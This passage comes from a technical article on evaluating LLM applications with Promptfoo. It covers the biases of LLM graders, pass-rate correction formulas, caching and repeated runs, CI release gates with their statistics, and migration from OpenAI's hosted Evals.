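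Agreement between several graders does not guarantee that their scores match human ones. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three graders on answers about European human rights cases. The graders ranked the experimental settings in the same order, but their scores followed a shared pattern that differed from the human scores. A grader that repeats its own verdicts is not necessarily reliable either. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two locally run graders with nine people on 300 responses. The people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967, so inconsistent human ratings are unlikely to explain why the graders disagreed with them.

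An imperfect grader can still be worth using because human grading is expensive. RAND, a US research institute, found that its graders were off by 9 to 25 percentage points on average when scoring open-ended answers. The best one did at least as well as a small pilot group of nonexperts, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

### Bias toward position, length and related models

When a grader compares two answers, their order can change which one it picks. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this on 1,120 pairs of answers by swapping their order. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25 percent of pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44 percent and Llama 3 8B on 76 percent. These are small models, and stronger graders may do better.

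Verdicts that change with the order are also less accurate. The four graders in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) matched the reference answer on 60 to 69 percent of pairs with stable verdicts, but on only 47 to 51 percent of pairs whose verdicts changed, which is about as good as guessing. Anyone using `select-best` can check for this problem by reversing the order of the prompts and models and rerunning the comparison.

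`llm-rubric` usually judges one output at a time, so the order of answers doesn't matter, but the order of items in the rubric can. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found position bias in lists of possible scores and in lists of criteria.

The evidence that graders favor longer responses is weaker. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer response won 53.7 percent of 149,290 comparisons derived from graders' rankings. Some of that preference may not be bias, since longer answers are sometimes better.

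Several studies have found that graders favor their own outputs, but the size and even the direction of this bias vary. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In *UDA* (2025), the bias on one set of questions ranged from −38 to +90 percent, depending on the grader.

The preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied graders that handle images as well as text, and found a positive preference in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of this kind among its frontier graders. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a simple score difference can reflect both favoritism and real quality, since a grader may prefer a related model's answers because they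 are better.

This matters most when Promptfoo users compare models from different companies. If they provide an OpenAI key and don't name a grader, a model from OpenAI, which also owns Promptfoo, grades both OpenAI's models and their competitors.

### Making a grader more reliable

Promptfoo recommends rubrics that ask for one specific thing and a yes-or-no verdict. For example, "includes the steps for canceling and invents no refund policy" is better than "Is this a good answer?", which leaves the grader to decide what good means. hamel.dev's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* also recommends pass-or-fail checks, based on errors the application actually makes. A real estate assistant might mix up types of client, for example, which a general similarity score won't detect.

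Whether graders should give yes-or-no verdicts isn't settled. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which used six datasets, found that graders matched people best on a scale from 0 to 5. A scale may suit a team tracking gradual improvement, but a team deciding whether to release a change still has to choose a cutoff. Splitting one rubric into several also has a drawback, because the false failures of the separate checks add up.

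To limit family bias, a team can choose a grader from a company whose models it isn't testing. It can also specify an exact version so that the grader doesn't change between runs. The grader still has to be good at the task, because a weak neutral grader may make the results less accurate than a strong one with a slight bias would.

Promptfoo also suggests a majority vote, with three graders in an `assert-set` that requires at least two of them to pass the output. This triples the grading cost and reduces random errors, but it can't correct errors that all three graders share. Promptfoo's sample uses three OpenAI models, which are especially likely to share errors.

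The most direct way to test a grader is to compare its results with human labels. Promptfoo recommends having people label 30 to 50 varied examples, then revising the rubric until the grader agrees with more than 90 percent of the labels. The team then checks the grader on a second set that it never used for revisions. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), an early study of this process, found that people change their criteria while grading, so a team should recheck its first labels after it settles on a rubric.

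A grader's overall agreement with people can be misleading. If people judge 46 of 50 outputs to be good, a grader that passes all 50 agrees with them 92 percent of the time but catches no bad outputs. The team should instead record the share of good outputs that the grader passes and the share of bad ones.

### Correcting a pass rate

With those two figures, a team can estimate how many outputs are really good. The observed pass rate includes good outputs that the grader rightly passed and bad ones that it wrongly passed:

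observed pass rate = share good × pass rate for good outputs + share bad × pass rate for bad outputs

Since the share of bad outputs is 1 minus the share of good ones, the equation can be rearranged:

share good = (observed pass rate − pass rate for bad outputs) / (pass rate for good outputs − pass rate for bad outputs)

Suppose a grader passes 95 percent of good outputs and 40 percent of bad ones, and the observed pass rate is 80 percent. The estimated share of good outputs is (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 73 percent. In a set of 1,000 outputs, about 727 would be good and 273 bad. About 691 of the good outputs and 109 of the bad ones would pass, which gives the observed total of 800.

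The errors also make improvements look smaller. If a new prompt raises the observed rate from 80 to 85 percent, the estimated share of good outputs rises from 73 to 82 percent.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The paper adds a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels. For the example above, with 1,000 graded outputs and human labels for 100 good and 100 bad ones, this method gives a 95 percent interval of about 64 to 82 percent. With only 20 good and 20 bad examples, a total within the 30 to 50 that Promptfoo recommends, the interval runs from 57 to almost 100 percent. A sample that small can expose a bad rubric, but it is too small for a useful correction.

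Sometimes the estimate is more precise without the grader. If people judged 200 randomly chosen outputs and found 73 percent good, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 9 for the corrected estimate from 200 labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. For all seven, using the human labels directly gave a more precise estimate than using them to correct the grader. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that the corrected estimate was more precise.

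The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the labeled examples and the new outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one correction to two models can make their comparison less accurate. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Mistral's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero.

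Correcting each model separately with the same formula gave an interval too wide to be useful, from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, a method that relies more on the human labels when the grader is poor, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model and publishing them with the results. If the error rates are high or differ widely between models, the team should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favorable result.

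## What repeated runs, release checks and published uses show

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the pass rate from one run is only an estimate. Promptfoo can reuse answers from an earlier run, so a second run improves the estimate only if it produces new ones.

### What the cache reuses

Promptfoo's cache stores responses from earlier runs. According to Promptfoo's *Caching*, each stored response has a key that includes the provider, the prompt or request, the provider's settings and, where relevant, the test's variables. Changing one word of a prompt changes the key, so Promptfoo makes a new call. Stored responses expire after 14 days by default.

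Promptfoo does not cache errors, so the next run retries failed calls. If it did, an outage of a few minutes could keep a test returning errors for two weeks. It does cache wrong answers, because the call itself succeeded.

The cache is useful when revising assertions. A developer who changes the "bonjour" check to also accept "salut" can rerun the translation file without paying for the translations again. But the rerun grades the same 12 outputs, so it provides no new information about how much the models' answers vary or how fast the models respond. To measure either, the developer has to add `--no-cache`, which makes fresh calls.

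Cached answers can also be out of date. If a team tests its own application over the web and then installs a new version at the same address, the requests look identical, so Promptfoo can return the old version's answers. The same can happen when a company updates a model without changing its name. Promptfoo's command-line reference lists the cache as off by default, while *Caching* lists it as on, so setting it explicitly is safer.

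### Repeating each test

The option `--repeat 10` runs every test ten times. Promptfoo keeps a separate cache space for each repeat, so the ten answers can differ. Running the command again can replay the same ten answers, unless the developer adds `--no-cache`. A team that always wants fresh repeats can put both settings in the Promptfoo configuration file:

```yaml
commandLineOptions:
  repeat: 10
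  cache: false
```

Repeats are most useful for finding occasional failures. If an assistant reveals a customer's address in 5 percent of its answers to a certain question, ten runs have a 40 percent chance of exposing the problem, and it takes 59 runs to reach 95 percent.

The developer also has to decide how many repeats must pass. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) argue that this depends on the requirement. An output format should be correct in every run, while a polite tone might be required in only a majority of runs. They compared Promptfoo with DeepEval and Giskard, two other open-source testing tools, and found that none of the three combined the results of repeated runs into one verdict.

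Promptfoo applies the strict rule by default, so one failed repeat fails the whole run. A majority rule requires custom code, which the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, wrote for their tests of coding agents. An example in Chromium's *Prompt Evaluation* runs a test 10 times and requires 5 passes. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time would pass this test more than 99 percent of the time, and one that succeeds only half the time would still pass 62 percent of the time, so the rule would catch a collapse but could easily miss a serious decline. Some other tools do part of this work automatically. For instance, the `repeat` option in Pydantic's *Multi-Run Evaluation* aggregates the results.

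Dobslaw and colleagues found other gaps. Promptfoo and DeepEval could run many tests together but had no explicit way to link them to a shared goal, such as resisting malicious instructions. All three tools could generate varied inputs, but none measured whether the variety was sufficient. People could label outputs, but the tools did little to help people and graders refine their judgments together. The paper compares features as they stood in late 2024 and early 2025 and does not test which tool finds more faults.

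### From a prompt change to a release decision

Many teams run evals through continuous integration (CI), a system of automatic checks that can block a change to code or prompts. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer proposes a change in a pull request, which colleagues review before accepting it. The workflow in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* has four steps:

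1. A pull request that changes a prompt or the configuration file starts the job.
2. The job runs `promptfoo eval`.
3. Promptfoo exports the results as JSON for scripts, HTML for people or JUnit XML, a format that CI systems can display as a test report.
4. A check called a quality gate reads the results and allows or blocks the change.

The GitHub action described in Promptfoo's *Testing Prompts with GitHub Actions* also posts a before-and-after comparison on the pull request, with a link to the web viewer.

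This trigger misses some changes. An application can get worse without any edit to the prompt because its document search changed or the provider updated the model. A team can cover these cases by adding other files to the trigger and running the eval on a schedule.

The official examples install the latest version of Promptfoo each time, so the testing tool can change between runs. They restore the cache from earlier jobs, so part of a release check may use old answers. They also include `--share`, which uploads the results. For a release decision, a team should normally pin the version and turn off the cache. If the data is confidential, it should also remove `--share`.

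Promptfoo reports the outcome to the CI system through an exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. Zero means success. According to Promptfoo, `promptfoo eval` returns 100 if a test fails or the pass rate is too low, and 1 for any other error. `PROMPTFOO_PASS_RATE_THRESHOLD` sets the required pass rate, which is 100 percent by default. This threshold applies to the whole run, unlike test-case thresholds, which apply to a single output.

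The CI guide also uses the `--fail-on-error` option, but the command-line reference from May 2026 doesn't list it. Before relying on it, a team can check that a deliberately failing test blocks a change.

### How chance affects a gate

Suppose a team has 40 tests and requires 95 percent of them to pass, so it allows two failures. The system's true pass rate, meaning its long-run average on questions like these, is exactly 95 percent. If the tests pass or fail independently, the chance of at most two failures is:

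0.95⁴⁰ + 40 × 0.05 × 0.95³⁹ + 780 × 0.05² × 0.95³⁸ ≈ 0.68

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two failures. The system therefore fails the gate about 32 percent of the time, even though nothing about it has changed. Weaker systems can also get through:

| True pass rate | Chance of passing a 95% gate | Chance of passing all 40 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 67% |
| 95% | 68% | 13% |
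| 90% | 22% | 1% |
| 85% | 5% | Less than 1% |

The last column shows the effect of Promptfoo's default, which allows no failures. Even a system with a true pass rate of 99 percent would fail one run in three.

Adding tests doesn't help if the gate stays at the system's own pass rate. With 400 tests, the 95 percent system would fail the 95 percent gate about 44 percent of the time. The team also needs a margin between the pass rate it expects and one too low to release. With 400 tests and a gate at 92.5 percent, the 95 percent system would fail only about 1 percent of the time, while a 90 percent system would pass about 5 percent of the time.

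Running the same tests before and after a prompt change gives the team more evidence, because it can look at just the tests whose verdict changed. If five verdicts changed and all five went from pass to fail, the new prompt is probably worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all five going from pass to fail would be only 1 in 32.

These calculations cover chance variation only. A grader that passes bad answers would still distort the result with 400 tests.

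### Reporting the uncertainty

The results file described in Promptfoo's documentation gives the numbers of successes, failures and errors, but no margin of error. According to *Scoring Metrics* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), scorers in Inspect, its open-source evaluation framework, typically report accuracy with a standard error, and developers can add a 95 percent confidence interval.

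For pass-or-fail results, UK AISI recommends the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and for pass rates near 0 or 100 percent. If 38 of 40 tests pass, the Wilson interval runs from about 83 to 99 percent. Inspect's general-purpose interval would run from 88 to 102 percent, even though a pass rate can't exceed 100 percent. Promptfoo users can calculate a Wilson interval from the exported counts.

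Repeating the same tests can make the confidence interval misleadingly narrow. If 38 tests pass every time and two fail every time, ten repeats produce 380 passes out of 400, and a simple Wilson interval narrows to 92–97 percent. But the team has still tried only 40 questions, so it has learned almost nothing from the repeats about how the system would handle others. By default, Inspect averages each question's repeats before it calculates the accuracy and standard error. It can also adjust the error for groups of related questions. A Promptfoo user has to make these adjustments separately.

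### The food-stamp tests

A published pass rate can leave out a lot, as Dave Guarino's questions about SNAP show. Willison's rerun of them in April 2025 used two types of check. For the question about drug felonies in Kentucky, the model had to answer YES, NO or REFUSE, and code looked for "YES". Another question came from someone whose application had been denied because of income and who wanted to know "ALL" the options. The rubric Willison quotes required the answer to mention an appeal or a fair hearing, so an answer that mentioned an appeal but missed every other option could pass.

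Promptfoo printed a pass rate of 44.57 percent because it counted the errors from the wrongly named Google key. The formula in Promptfoo's CI guide leaves out errors and would give 62.4 percent for the same run.

Both figures combine results from several models. The test set has 25 cases, so the 175 cells correspond to seven models and the 50 errors to two of them. The 62.4 percent is an average over the other five. Each model's pass rate depends on only 25 answers. A model that passed 16 of them would have a pass rate of 64 percent, with a Wilson interval from about 45 to 80 percent.

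Ten fresh repeats would have cost less than $33 plus grading, based on Willison's calculation that the tested models' tokens would have cost $3.28 even at the most expensive model's price. The repeats would have shown how stable the answers were, but not how the models handle other SNAP questions.

### When every call fails

A release check that ignores errors can pass a change without testing it. One sample gate in Promptfoo's CI guide blocks a change only if the number of failures is above zero, and errors don't count as failures. If an API key expires and all 40 calls return errors, the script still prints "All tests passed!"

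Another sample gate divides the number of successes by the total of successes and failures, which in this case is zero divided by zero. In an ordinary Bash script, the calculation fails, the next comparison has no number to use, and the script continues without blocking the change. GitHub's default shell settings would stop the job at the failed calculation.

The exit code should normally catch the problem before either script runs. Promptfoo counted errors in Willison's printed pass rate, so a run with only errors should have a pass rate of 0 percent and return exit code 100. But the command-line reference doesn't specify how errors count toward the threshold, so a team should confirm this by running the workflow with a wrong key.

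The exit code also makes the sample 95 percent gate hard to use. By default, one failed test makes `promptfoo eval` return 100, which usually stops the job before the script can calculate whether 95 percent passed. A team might solve this by ignoring the exit code, but then an error-only run could get through. It is safer to set `PROMPTFOO_PASS_RATE_THRESHOLD=95` and add a check that includes errors:

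```bash
jq -e '.results.stats |
  .errors == 0 and
  .successes + .failures == 40 and
  .successes >= 38' results.json
```

This command allows the change only if there are no errors, all 40 tests produced a verdict and at least 38 passed. Requiring the full count catches a run limited to five tests by a filter someone forgot to remove. Requiring zero errors catches a run that reached its time limit, because Promptfoo marks the remaining tests as errors. However, one network fault also blocks the change until someone reruns the job.

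Retired models can cause the same problem. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 11 December 2026 as the removal date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. After that, tests that request this exact version through OpenAI's API will return only errors. Specifying an exact model version keeps results comparable for a while, but the team has to replace the model before its removal date.

### Moving from OpenAI's hosted Evals

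Many developers have had to rebuild their tests in 2026 because OpenAI is closing its hosted Evals product, including the graders. OpenAI announced the closure on 3 June. It scheduled the product to become read-only on 31 October and the dashboard and API to shut down on 30 November.

OpenAI's migration guide maps the main parts across as follows:

| OpenAI Evals | Promptfoo |
|---|---|
| Test data | Test cases and variables |
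| Prompts | `prompts` |
| Models | `providers` |
| Graders | Assertions and metrics |

Simple tests are easy to move. OpenAI's *Working with evals* includes a test that sorts support tickets into Hardware, Software or Other and compares each answer with a human label. In Promptfoo, an `equals` assertion can make the same comparison:

```yaml
prompts:
  - 'Classify this ticket as Hardware, Software or Other. Reply with one word: {{ticket_text}}'

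providers:
  - openai:gpt-6-astra

defaultTest:
  assert:
    - type: equals
      value: '{{correct_label}}'

tests:
  - vars:
      ticket_text: My monitor won't turn on!
      correct_label: Hardware
```

Other tests take more work because users have to recreate their graders by hand, along with any tools, agents or custom providers that the new configuration doesn't yet include. OpenAI warns that similarity scores may differ between the two systems and advises users to validate rebuilt graders, especially those that use a model. Its guide uses `--no-cache` for the first run. Old results stay separate from new Promptfoo runs, and features such as dataset review don't transfer.

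The guide describes a manual process. In *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's user forum, cboisen reported looking for an export that Promptfoo could run and finding only a JSONL file, which stores one record per line as text. Another participant explained that this file contains the results of a completed run, not the full test.

A team that saved those results before the closure can still extract the old outputs and run its new assertions on them with `--model-outputs`. Since the outputs are the same, any difference in the verdicts must come from the checks or the grader. A fresh run would mix those differences with changes in the model's answers.

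The closure also creates a risk for teams that forget about an old test. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, warns that a test that never ran can be harder to notice than a failed one if the release system still allows the release. This could happen if a script calls the closed service and ignores the resulting error.

### How application tests differ from benchmarks

GPQA is a standard benchmark of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers, and Inspect's documentation includes it as an example. Researchers can compare two GPQA scores if both come from the same questions, instructions and scoring method.

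For application tests, *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* recommends labeling a small sample of the application's own inputs and outputs, then rerunning the eval with each configuration change. The practical reason, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, is that teams without evals may discover problems only after release.

In Chromium's tests, coding agents fix broken tests or add test coverage in Chromium's code. Chromium's *Eval Directory* describes the set as a way to detect regressions, things that used to work and no longer do. The SNAP tests check knowledge of benefit rules, so a 60 percent pass rate on one set can't usefully be compared with 60 percent on the other.

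A benchmark has to keep its questions fixed so that old and new scores remain comparable, while an application's test set grows as the team adds tests for new kinds of failure. These additions can lower the pass rate even if the product has improved. To measure progress, the team can run the old and new versions of the application on the same updated tests.
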